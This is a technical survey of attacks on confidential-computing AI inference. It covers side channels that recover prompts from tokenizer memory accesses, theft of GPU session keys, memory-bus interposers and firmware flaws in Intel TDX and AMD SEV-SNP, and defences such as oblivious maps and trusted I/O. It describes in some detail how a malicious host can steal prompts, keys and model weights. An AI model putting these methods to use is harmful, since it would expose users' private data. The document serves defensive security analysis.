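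After that, the host needs to watch each prompt only once. Hornetz and colleagues tested this with llama.cpp, a widely used inference program, in a guest with one processor core and 8 GB of memory. The prompts were 500 one-sentence questions from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial language model, separated each prompt from the fragments around it.

They scored each result by the edit distance *d*, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered text *P′* into the original *P*:

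*similarity = 1 − d / max(|P|, |P′|)*

For example, a 40-character prompt with four wrong characters scores 90%.

In another test, they made up 500 customer profiles, each with a name, address, US Social Security number and credit card. This time they counted a detail as stolen only if it appeared exactly in the output, and they didn't use a language model to clean up the output.

| Result | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
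| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenize a question under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

The attack recovered long items such as addresses less reliably, often because of trivial errors. With Llama 3.2, the full stop in "Ave." tended to become a slash. A thief could still use such an address, so the exact-match figures understate the harm. The delay is also too short for most users to notice.

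Both models have only about a billion parameters, but size matters less here than in an attack on the weights, because the host needs to know the vocabulary instead. A company that fine-tunes a public model usually keeps that model's vocabulary, so encrypting the model file doesn't help. A model with its own secret vocabulary would resist the attack as described, but few companies build one.

The test guest ran the whole model on its CPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would work equally well if the model ran on a GPU, because the tokenizer would stay on the CPU. Their argument is convincing because it doesn't depend on I/O protection, though they didn't run the attack on a guest with a GPU. A busy commercial service would differ more from the test. It may tokenize several prompts at once on different cores, which would mix up the accesses, and may use a tokenizer with a different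 table. The accuracy figures also assume that the host has already found the table.

The model's answers may be vulnerable too. To turn token numbers back into text, llama.cpp reads from an array of 40-byte entries. The position of each read reveals the token, in the ideal case unambiguously, but Hornetz and colleagues didn't test this.

### Other attacks on tokens and access patterns

TDXRay's methods rely on features of Intel's processors, but AMD SEV-SNP guests also reveal which pages they use. SNPeek (2025), which shares six of its seven authors with TDXRay, is a framework for analysing side channels in privacy applications on confidential VMs. TDXRay cites it for its work on access patterns under SEV-SNP, not for recovering prompts, so a comparable attack on an AMD guest is likely but unproven.

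In 2025, Adiletta and Sunar used the CPU cache to extract tokens from a language model. Their attacker was another program on the same machine, with no control over the victim's pages, and the victim had no hardware protection against the host. The attack is therefore relevant to people who share an ordinary server. It doesn't show that the method would work against TDX or SEV-SNP, where a malicious host has more power than such a program but also has to get past the hardware protection.

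TDXRay threatens more AI services than Jo and colleagues' SparSEEty because almost all services tokenize on the CPU. SparSEEty works only if the CPU also runs the model.

### Tokenization with constant access patterns

Intel excludes this kind of side channel from its threat model and leaves developers to deal with it. On their website, Hornetz and colleagues call the problem a known limitation of TDX and say they told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. Intel had already made some side-channel attacks harder, for example by trying to stop the host from running a guest one instruction at a time, but TDXRay doesn't need to run the guest that way.

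AMD's *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025), which responds to a different attack, repeats the company's advice that developers avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. Cryptographers have followed this advice for years, but an ordinary tokenizer makes such accesses for every word it processes.

The best-tested remedy is a data-oblivious map, a table whose access pattern looks the same whichever entry the program looks up. Hornetz and colleagues put the whole Llama 3.2 vocabulary in such a map and looked up 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia text. The lookups took between 53 and 369 times as long as with a standard table, but still only microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 5 milliseconds, far less than the model takes to answer it.

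The map reserves the same space for every entry, so a lower limit on entry length makes it smaller and more efficient. A 32-byte limit would exclude 3,976 of Llama's tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. An 8-byte limit would exclude 10% of the tokens in that sample. The speed test ran on a desktop processor, outside a confidential VM, so a service would have to measure performance on its own servers.

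An oblivious map hides which token the guest looks up but not how many lookups it makes, so the host could still estimate the length of the prompt. The guest would also have to convert the answer's tokens back into text without revealing which ones it uses. Any other code that handles the text, such as a filter that searches prompts for forbidden words, needs the same protection.

A simpler change would be to choose a secret, random hash function each time the service starts, so that the host couldn't calculate in advance which tokens share a bucket. Hornetz and colleagues don't consider this a complete solution, because an attacker might recover the secret or find a method that doesn't need it.

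The guest could also watch for the attack. Blocking pages causes many extra page faults and cache misses, which TDX lets a guest count. A monitor could stop the service when the counts are abnormal, although MWAIT-Probe causes no page faults and would be harder to notice. Intel could also change the hardware or the TDX module to let owners who never need to move a guest turn off page blocking, or to keep the host's cache accesses separate from the guest's. Hornetz and colleagues haven't tested either change, and current TDX processors don't support them.

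### Stealing the keys to the GPU traffic

A host that can read the guest's private memory can read prompts and answers directly instead of inferring them. It can also read the keys that protect the GPU traffic, because the guest must keep its copies in memory during the session.

The 32 copy-engine keys that Gu and colleagues counted take up only 1,024 bytes, but they could let the host recover a whole model. The host could save the ciphertext of the model's weights as it passes through the bounce buffers, then decrypt it after obtaining the keys. This would work even if the guest had since reused the memory that held the weights, as it may do after loading them, leaving no complete copy outside the GPU. The host would also need each message's IV, which it could probably work out because the IVs follow a count.

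The keys would also let the host calculate valid authentication tags. It could then alter weights on their way to the GPU, or tokens on their way back, without causing an error.

If the guest replaced the keys regularly and erased the old ones, a host that stole the current keys could decrypt only the traffic recorded since the last change. For a service that loads its weights at start-up, the most useful time to replace the keys would be right after loading. These points are inferred from the design, and no published attack appears to have taken GPU session keys from a confidential VM.

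### Attacks through software

StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed in January 2026, lets the host change the guest's stack pointer. This processor register marks a running program's current position in the stack, the area of memory where the program keeps temporary data and return addresses. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes how the host can do this by exploiting the stack engine, a component of AMD's processors that helps to keep track of the register. The program then uses the wrong data or returns to the wrong place in its code.

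According to The Hacker News (2026), StackWarp lets an attacker with privileged control of the host run malicious code inside the guest, on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. CISPA lists demonstrations against OpenSSH, RSA keys and sudo, the program that gives Linux users administrator rights. StackWarp doesn't decrypt memory by itself, but an attacker with administrator rights in the guest could read the inference program's memory, including its GPU keys. The result would be much like that of Hetzelt's driver exploits, but without requiring a flaw in the guest's software. AMD has released microcode patches, which change the behaviour of the processor's built-in instructions.

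Fabricked attacks SEV-SNP earlier, while the server is starting. The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric, and host software configures some of its routes. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde redirect this traffic so that AMD's security processor proceeds as if it had set up SEV-SNP's protections when it hasn't. The host can then read and write anywhere in the guest's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time and needs only software. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5, and AMD has published firmware updates that also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4.

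Other attacks have exploited similar mistakes. RMPocalypse also targeted the period when the server sets up SEV-SNP. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, tricked the security processor by changing the addresses of devices inside the chip. XCA's *Mior* (2026) uses another route through Infinity Fabric, sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device gives the expected replies, so the checks succeed, but the protections in real memory never take effect. Khandelwal reported in November 2026 that Mior needs control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*).

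*SKYFALL*, which Khandelwal also covers, is a side-channel attack that reads actual data. To save time, AMD's cache uses a short hash of an address to predict where the data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can pick an address that makes the processor briefly use data left behind by a protected guest. The attack recovers parts of an SEV-SNP guest's state. AMD's earlier defences against related attacks left gaps.

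A key server that refuses guests on unpatched firmware gives some protection, even against a host that can forge attestation reports. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign a valid report for the new version. This doesn't help if AMD hasn't fixed the flaw or if an attacker steals the signing key from a patched machine.

### Attacks through the memory bus

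In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix showed that an attacker can steal such a key. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a circuit board between the processor and a memory module that records the data passing through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000.

The interposer captures only ciphertext, but Intel and AMD use a form of AES that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a location can hold only a few different values, an attacker can learn which ciphertext stands for each one. *TEE.fail* (2025) used this to extract secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. AMD's newest processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it didn't stop an interposer on the bus.

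An attacker who has an attestation key doesn't need the genuine guest. They can run the service on an unprotected machine and sign a report stating that it is protected. The researchers also used the stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without protection. Encrypting the GPU traffic doesn't help in that case, because the attacker controls the guest's end of the connection and has the session keys.

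*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) uses an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, to stop data from reaching memory. The interposer makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and hides the error from the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. SEV-SNP, TDX and Intel's older SGX technology are all vulnerable because they don't check that encrypted memory is up to date.

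On TDX, the researchers used this to attack the page tables that only the TDX module should be able to change. When the module clears a new table, DDRop discards the write, leaving entries that the attacker prepared earlier. A guest under the attacker's control can then reach any address in the server's memory. What it can do there depends on how the owner of the server has configured TDX:

- In the default mode, it can damage another guest's settings. The damaged settings decrypt to random values, which gives each attempt a 50% chance of turning on debug mode. The host can then read the victim's memory through Intel's own debugging interface and put the original settings back. The victim's attestation reports don't change.
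- In the stronger mode, which adds cryptographic integrity checks, it can't tamper with other guests like this. But it can still change its own launch measurement and pass for a trusted guest.

The attacker needs only one short visit to install the board, then runs the rest of the attack from software. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

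| Attack | Access needed | Result | Platforms | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Privileged control of the host | Attacker's code runs in the guest | SEV-SNP, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode patches |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of host software, including during boot | Host reads and writes guest memory and forges attestation | SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 | Firmware updates |
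| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, interposer | Theft of keys, including attestation keys | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | None planned |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the host and one physical visit | Full access to guests and forged attestation on TDX, less on SEV-SNP | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | No simple software patch |

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it won't mitigate TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. According to SC Media, Intel doesn't plan to either, and both companies have said that DDRop is outside their threat models. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. The provider's technicians can open the servers, and someone could install an interposer before delivery. Their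 objection is fair, though an owner who worries only about intruders in the provider's software can give these two attacks less weight.

### Which route is easier?

Watching the tokenizer is the best demonstrated way for an attacker to get prompts. It reveals the text itself and needs control of the host's software, which the threat model already assumes, but no soldering, reboot or unpatched flaw. Analyzing encrypted network packets takes even less effort, but in experiments it mostly revealed topics.

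Watching the tokenizer doesn't reveal the weights, so a host would have to break into private memory or find a different side channel to steal a proprietary model. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, one such attack, HyperTheft (2024), extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. Ciphertext Hiding is meant to stop a hypervisor from observing such changes.

The attacks on memory isolation give the attacker much more, but most of their demonstrations don't involve AI. StackWarp targeted login and encryption software, and DDRop enabled debug mode and forged measurements. TEE.fail is the exception, because it defeated the attestation that an AI service with an NVIDIA GPU relies on. These attacks should still work against a guest that runs a language model, since they don't depend on what the guest does with its memory. They are harder to carry out, though,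 because the attacker has to find an unpatched server or get into the building.

A service should fix its tokenizer before padding its GPU transfers, because an ordinary tokenizer exposes prompts to a working attack and nobody has shown the attack that padding would prevent. Replacing the tokenizer's table adds a few milliseconds per prompt and doesn't require new hardware.

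## Would direct device access to private memory close these channels?

Direct access would close some of these channels. If a GPU could use the guest's private memory, the guest would no longer need a bounce buffer for GPU traffic, and the queues that the host can now read could move to memory it can't read. The host could still observe the timing of the traffic, and the guest would still share memory with virtual disks and network cards. The guest would also have to trust each device's firmware with more data. The hardware support for direct access is called trusted I/O. As of December 2026, Linux appears to have only part of the necessary software, and no cloud provider appears to offer trusted I/O for GPUs.

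### What the bounce buffer costs

Much of the pressure to remove the bounce buffer comes from its effect on speed. *Bifrost* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much processor time it uses in a guest that sends a lot of network traffic. When the guest ran Memcached, an in-memory cache, on an Intel server set up to imitate TDX, the bounce buffer used 19.45% of the processor's time, about half for copying and half for keeping track of the buffers. On a real AMD SEV-ES guest, the figure was 14%.

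Newer results for whole applications vary. Microsoft's *Closing the Azure Confidential VM Performance Gap with Intel® TDX* reports tests that Intel published in August 2026. A TDX guest kept 97% of an ordinary VM's speed when running a website and 86% with a PostgreSQL database. Intel plans to repeat the database test when a faster network path is available. The published results don't show how much of the loss comes from the bounce buffer.

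GPU traffic has to be encrypted as well as copied. Yang, Sonji and Jog measured a copying speed of about 3 gigabytes per second on an H100 with a TDX guest in confidential mode (*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*). At that speed, 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 46 seconds to load. On the newer B300, Yin and Wang measured 11.3 gigabytes per second in confidential mode for a program with one CUDA context, compared with 55.5 with the mode off.

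The effect on a running service depends on how often it moves data:

| Model served on a B300 by Yin and Wang | Tokens per second, mode off | Tokens per second, mode on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, at a limited request rate | 1,193 | 1,180 | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 | 2,873 | −13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 | 2,022 | −14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 | 3,981 | −24.7% |
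| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5,583 | 4,040 | −27.6% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They lose more because they make more small transfers per token. The GPU's own calculations hardly slow down. In a matrix multiplication test, the B300 kept 99.8% of its normal speed.

In a separate run with Qwen3.6-27B, Yin and Wang found that 1,138 small copies from the guest to the GPU accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds on average instead of 32. They attribute part of this delay to a setup time of about 330 microseconds per copy, which they inferred from timings inside the guest without tracing the driver or the copy engines.

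Copying slows faster GPUs proportionally more, because their calculations take less time while the copies take about as long. The same serving software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the B300.

NVIDIA reports that inference on Blackwell keeps up to 98% of its normal speed in confidential mode. That is close to Yin and Wang's result for a service whose limited request rate leaves the GPU idle some of the time. The 98% is a best case, so other workloads may slow down more. NVIDIA and Yin and Wang's company both have an interest in the results, and Yin and Wang's B300 figures mostly come from single runs, so an operator would do better to test the intended model and load.

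### Making the existing route faster

Some of this slowdown comes from software designed to overlap copies. The serving program vLLM normally collects the results of one step while preparing the next. In confidential mode the copies run one at a time, so trying to overlap them only adds work. When Yin and Wang turned this feature off, Qwen3.6-27B's throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the throughput lost relative to an unprotected GPU.

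PipeLLM, a research system for Hopper GPUs, predicts which block of data the model will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is still busy with the current one. If the prediction is right, the ciphertext is ready when the program asks for a copy. Normally the guest doesn't start encrypting until then, and the GPU may have to wait.

Because the IV in AES-GCM depends on the message count, a wrong prediction forces the guest to encrypt data again. Suppose the guest encrypts a block of KV cache as message 731, but a new prompt has to go first. The prompt becomes message 731, and the guest has to encrypt the cache again as message 732. It also has to keep the discarded ciphertext in private memory, because exposing two messages encrypted with the same key and IV could reveal the prompt.

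PipeLLM hides the time spent on encryption but doesn't let copies overlap. On Blackwell, the lack of overlap seems to matter more than encryption time. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's fastest encryption instructions but left the ordinary hardware encryption on, throughput fell by only 3.4%.

Bifrost speeds up network traffic by removing a copy. The guest writes outgoing TLS ciphertext directly into shared memory and decrypts incoming traffic directly from it, reading each piece of incoming data only once to prevent a double fetch. Bifrost also has the host combine small packets into larger ones before the guest processes them. With both changes, some applications ran up to 21.5% faster than in an ordinary VM.

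None of these methods hides anything more from the host. The data still passes through shared memory, and the host can still see how much arrives and when.

### How trusted I/O admits a device

Trusted I/O combines three standards. SPDM authenticates the device, and NVIDIA's driver already uses it to agree on keys with the GPU. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls when a device may join a confidential VM.

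A trusted component on the server's processor, called the TEE Security Manager or TSM, handles the process together with a Device Security Manager (DSM) inside the device. The host starts the process, but it doesn't have to be trusted to carry the messages honestly. *PCI/TSM: Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, a proposed Linux patch, and the overview by Gu and colleagues describe the following steps:

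1. The TSM authenticates the device with SPDM and opens an encrypted session with the DSM.
2. The two sides set up IDE. From then on, the hardware at each end of the link encrypts the contents of PCIe packets and checks them for changes.
3. The host assigns the device to a guest, and the guest asks to lock it. The device checks that its own settings are secure. If anyone changes them afterwards, it goes into an error state. A locked device may not yet access private memory.
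4. The guest collects the device's certificates, firmware measurements and a report on its configuration, and compares them with its owner's policy. It can also leave this decision to a remote service.
5. The guest accepts the device, which moves from the "locked" state to the "run" state.
6. The IOMMU lets the device use the guest's private memory. The device marks each trusted request with one bit, called the T bit.

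The guest must lock the device before checking it. Otherwise, the host could change the device's settings between the check and the first transfer, which would be the same kind of flaw as a double fetch.

When an inference program then loads a block of weights, the GPU requests the block at its private address, and the IOMMU checks that this GPU belongs to this guest. The processor decrypts the block as it leaves memory, and the PCIe hardware encrypts it again before sending it to the GPU. The guest's CPU doesn't copy or encrypt the data.

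Direct device access would also remove the keys for the GPU traffic from the guest's memory. The link hardware and its security managers hold the IDE keys, so the guest shouldn't need a copy.

Williams, who maintains this part of Linux, writes that the standard covers virtual functions as well as whole devices. A virtual function is a slice of a physical device that appears as a separate device, so one network card could serve several confidential guests at once.

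### Intel, AMD and Arm

Intel calls its version TDX Connect, AMD calls its version SEV-TIO, and Arm provides the same function through device assignment for CCA. All three use the PCIe standards, so one GPU design could in principle work with any of them. They differ mainly in where the trusted component runs and how each configures which devices the IOMMU admits.

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO | Arm CCA |
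| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted component | The TDX module, software on the main processor | Firmware on AMD's separate security processor | The Realm Management Monitor, software on the main processor |
| Access to private memory | The TDX module manages address translation and the IOMMU enforces it | The IOMMU consults a Secure Device Table | The monitor manages address translation and Arm's IOMMU enforces it |

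In the kernel change *coco/tdx-host*, Gao (2026) notes that TDX, unlike the other designs, has no separate hardware device in charge. This affects how Linux communicates with TDX and may also affect how fast operators can fix a flaw. *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, a set of changes for Linux 7.2, lets an operator update the TDX module without rebooting the server. This becomes more useful as the module admits more devices to private memory.

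The Fabricked and BREAKFAST attacks both targeted AMD's security processor, a trusted component, by giving it false information about the hardware around it. SEV-TIO adds another task that this processor must perform correctly, and nobody has shown whether a similar attack could make it admit a false device.

### What is available

Linux developers divided the work into four phases, listed by Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest*:

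| Phase | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | PCIe link encryption, controlled by the host |
| 2 | Locking and accepting a device |
| 3 | Direct access to private memory and to the device's registers |
| 4 | Attestation of the device, with certificates and measurements |

Initial support arrived in Linux 6.19. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) says that this feature stops the host from snooping on a confidential VM's device traffic, but the release does not fully achieve that goal. Link encryption protects data on the wire, but the host can still read data that starts or ends in shared memory. A guest needs the later phases of support before its devices can stop using shared memory.

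Linux 6.19 supported one processor design, according to *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/tsm.c*. This was evidently AMD's, since Kardashevskiy's patches from 25 February continue the AMD work with phase 2. The corresponding update for Linux 7.0 only enlarged the buffers for attestation reports. In March, *PCI/TSM: PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026) proposed link encryption for Intel's processors. Xu hoped to get it into Linux 7.1 but called the target "quite aggressive". His patches don't include private memory access either.

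Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, where kernel developers plan their work, list open questions in phases 2 to 4, including how a guest gets private access to a device's registers and how it attests the device.

NVIDIA's software also still uses bounce buffers. Yin and Wang found them on a B300 with driver 595.58.03, which is newer than the driver 590 release that Gu and colleagues checked. Gu and colleagues expect trusted I/O on Blackwell but don't mention it for Hopper. Yang and colleagues note that the H100's version of PCIe doesn't natively support IDE, so operators with H100s shouldn't count on a driver update to add trusted I/O.

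The clearest progress in the cloud is in networking. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*, from November 2026, describes a demonstration of TDISP with Azure Boost, the hardware that handles networking and storage for Azure's servers. The demonstration ran at up to 400 gigabits per second without a bounce buffer, on Intel's sixth-generation Xeon processors. Microsoft lists several other features as available or in preview but gives no date for this one.

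The same announcement includes a preview of "accelerated networking", which gives a confidential VM a slice of a physical network card. The slice presumably still exchanges data with the guest through shared memory rather than trusted I/O, because the VMs in the preview use fifth-generation Xeons and Microsoft credits the sixth generation with making trusted devices possible. KVM Forum's *Shared device assignment* (2025) describes this kind of arrangement as a transitional step.

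Intel hasn't given availability dates for its planned expansion of TDX, including TDX Connect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

### What the host could no longer read or change

With full trusted I/O, NVIDIA could move the queues between the driver and the GPU into private memory. The host could then no longer read or change the queue metadata that Gu and colleagues found in plaintext.

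IDE would also encrypt SEC2's completion signals on the link, and they would arrive in private memory, where the host couldn't forge them.

Trusted I/O should also let the guest write directly to protected GPU memory through an encrypted connection. The driver could then stop using the GSP for small transfers, so a shared queue would no longer expose their timing.

Gu and colleagues give another reason to prefer this design. When all data must pass through a staging buffer, developers have to decide which pieces to protect and can miss some. If buffers start out private, exposing one takes a deliberate decision.

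These improvements depend on NVIDIA rewriting its software. A driver that supports both old and new servers might leave some queues in shared memory, where the host could still read them.

### What the host could still infer

Without a bounce buffer to watch, the host would need another way to estimate the size of a GPU transfer. It could still see the guest's network packets, which have produced the best results in traffic analysis. It might also notice when the device interrupts the guest, or use the server's performance counters to estimate how busy the PCIe link is. Nobody appears to have tested how much these signals reveal about a language model under trusted I/O.

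Trusted I/O might even strengthen one side channel. The timing attack by Song and colleagues worked when the victim's GPU wrote directly to many pages of main memory, but not when it used a bounce buffer. Trusted I/O would bring back such direct writes. Song and colleagues didn't test confidential VMs, so their result doesn't show that trusted I/O leaks, but it is a reason to test it.

IDE also leaves most of each packet's header readable, so someone with an analyser on the PCIe link could still record addresses, sizes and times, as they can today.

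Trusted I/O does nothing about the most effective prompt attack, which watches the tokenizer's memory accesses on the CPU.

### Devices that stay in shared memory

Virtual disks and virtual network cards can't use trusted I/O, because they are programs on the host with no chip of their own to attest. They will still need shared memory, and their drivers will still have to check every length and request number the host supplies.

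A provider can replace them with slices of physical devices, as Microsoft's demonstration does for networking. The data then reaches the network card without passing through the host's memory, but it still needs TLS after it leaves the card. Similarly, a trusted storage controller wouldn't remove the need for disk encryption, because the provider would still hold the stored blocks.

Even a trusted device may sometimes need shared memory. TDX Connect relies on it when a device starts up and when it recovers from an error, according to a KVM Forum session description. A host could probably cause such an error deliberately, for example by changing a setting on a locked device. The driver then has to stop sending secrets until the guest has checked and accepted the device again. If the driver kept sending them through shared memory without the encryption that NVIDIA's software uses today, the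 host would see them in plaintext.

Trusted I/O also covers only the link between the processor and the device. On servers with several B300 GPUs, a host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a guest can attest its GPUs but can't verify this program or the routes it configures. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own confidential VM.

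### Trusting the device's firmware

A guest that accepts a device must trust the device's firmware. Attestation shows which firmware version is running and whether the maker signed it, but signed firmware can still contain flaws.

For a GPU, the additional risk is moderate. It already handles the prompts, answers and weights as plaintext, so an attacker who controls its firmware can steal those under either design. With a bounce buffer, however, the GPU can't reach the rest of the guest's memory. If trusted I/O opened all of the guest's private memory to the GPU, the attacker could also steal the TLS and disk keys or write new code into the guest's kernel.

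Today a network card handles only packets that the guest has already encrypted with TLS, so a malicious card can do little beyond traffic analysis. If the guest gives the card direct access to private memory, a flaw in the card's firmware could expose prompts before they are encrypted. An owner might reasonably accept this risk for a GPU, which can't work without the data, but keep the network card on a bounce buffer, even though networking would be slower.

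The device's maker also matters. Azure Boost belongs to Microsoft, which also runs the cloud. Attestation can show that the card is running Microsoft's approved firmware, which protects against an intruder who has taken over the host's software. It gives less protection to a data owner who wants to keep data from Microsoft itself, unless someone independent can inspect that firmware.

The link encryption has had flaws of its own. In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three weaknesses in IDE. None of them breaks the encryption, but each can make a receiver accept data that is old or out of place:

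| Flaw | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-9612 | An attacker changes the order of packets without the receiver noticing |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A late reply gets matched to a newer request that has the same tag |
| CVE-2025-9614 | Old packets survive a change of keys and reach the new session |

An attacker needs physical or similarly low-level access to the link to exploit these flaws, which are rated low severity. That rating is reasonable for an owner who worries mainly about the host's software, but less reassuring for one who worries about the provider's technicians, whom IDE is also supposed to keep out. When data goes through a bounce buffer with AES-GCM encryption, the guest and the GPU count their own messages and would reject an old one, so this slower method is safer in this respect than an unpatched IDE link.

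PCI-SIG has issued corrections, but processor and device makers have to apply them to their products. The guest's policy should therefore require corrected firmware on both the processor and the device before the guest accepts the device.
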